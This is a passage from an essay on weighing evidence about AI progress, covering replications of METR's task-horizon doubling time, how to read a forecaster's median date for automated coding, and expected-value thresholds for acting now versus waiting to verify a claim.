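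The doubling time has better support, because the UK's AI Security Institute has measured it on different tasks from METR's, as have Holmes and Schmitt. The three groups' estimates differ, but all imply that horizons at least double within a year. If each result were four times as likely when this is true as when it is false, and the three results were fully independent, they would raise a reader's confidence from 50% to 98%. That confidence should be somewhat lower in practice, since AI companies may have trained their models on tasks like those in all three sets.

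This agreement doesn't make a doubling time of four months much more credible than one of six. It also gives less support to a broader claim that people often draw from the chart, that AI's usefulness in ordinary jobs is doubling at the same rate. All three groups used tasks with answers that a program can check. If progress is faster on such tasks than on messier work, all three would still have found fast growth. How independent their results are, in Goldman's terms, therefore depends partly on the claim. They are partly independent evidence about checkable tasks, but close to one repeated report about ordinary work.

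A dated forecast needs even more caution. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was mid-2028. A median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of happening, so even a reader who trusted him completely should be no more than 50% confident that it will happen by then. Headlines that present a median as a prediction omit the equal chance that the event happens later or never.

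Few readers should trust any forecaster completely on this question. To work out L, they would need to know how often Kokotajlo predicts a date like this when the event happens by then, and how often he does so when it doesn't. They can't learn that from his good record on shorter-term questions. A cruder method is to move part of the way towards his forecast. A reader who had given full automation by mid-2028 a 10% chance, and who gives Kokotajlo's view a third of the weight, would move to about 23%.

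A reader should not change her estimate again each time another forecaster gives a similar date, if those forecasters used the same METR data. She also should not ignore forecasters who expect slower progress. Hardwig thinks a layperson should suspend belief, if she can, when the best experts disagree. For a forecast date, that could mean spreading her probabilities over many years instead of picking the expert she likes best.

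### How sure to be before acting

Whether 23% or 80% is enough depends on what the reader intends to do. Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and would prevent a loss of $10 million if a claim about AI is true. The precaution is worth taking, on average, whenever the claim is more than 20% likely to be true. If a failed replication lowered the reader's confidence from 80% to 50%, the precaution would still be worth taking.

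Other decisions need far more confidence. A manager is considering replacing a team with AI agents because of a published time horizon. If the agents can do the work, the company saves $1 million, and if they can't, it loses $4 million, so she needs to be more than 80% sure before going ahead. One report as strong as the one in the Bayesian example would leave her at exactly 80%.

People who ask for verification sometimes overlook what is lost by waiting for it. In the case of the $10 million loss, suppose that a check takes six months, costs nothing and settles the question for certain. The table shows the average gain from acting now and from waiting for the answer, each compared with doing nothing.

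| Probability that the claim is true | Act now | Wait, if a third of the loss happens meanwhile | Wait, if none of it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0 | $0.9 million | $1.6 million |
| 50% | $3 million | $2.3 million | $4 million |
| 80% | $6 million | $3.7 million | $6.4 million |

If waiting does no harm, it is always better to check the claim first. If a third of the damage happens during the check, waiting is better only when the claim is less than about 38% likely to be true. Real checks cost money and are rarely conclusive, which strengthens the case for acting early when delay is harmful.

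Asking for verification can also be a way to put off a decision indefinitely. AI improves so quickly that when a check is finished, the people who asked for it could fairly object that it covered an old model and ask for another.

A reader facing a $10 million decision could pay to have new people timed on METR's longest tasks, which would cost under $100,000 before bonuses. The manager deciding whether to replace her team with agents could run a cheaper test. She could give the agents 20 jobs that her team has already finished, keep the finished work out of their reach, and have the team judge the results. This would not show whether METR's figure is right, but it would be more relevant to her decision than an audit of METR. She could also start by handing over only the work that is easy to take back.
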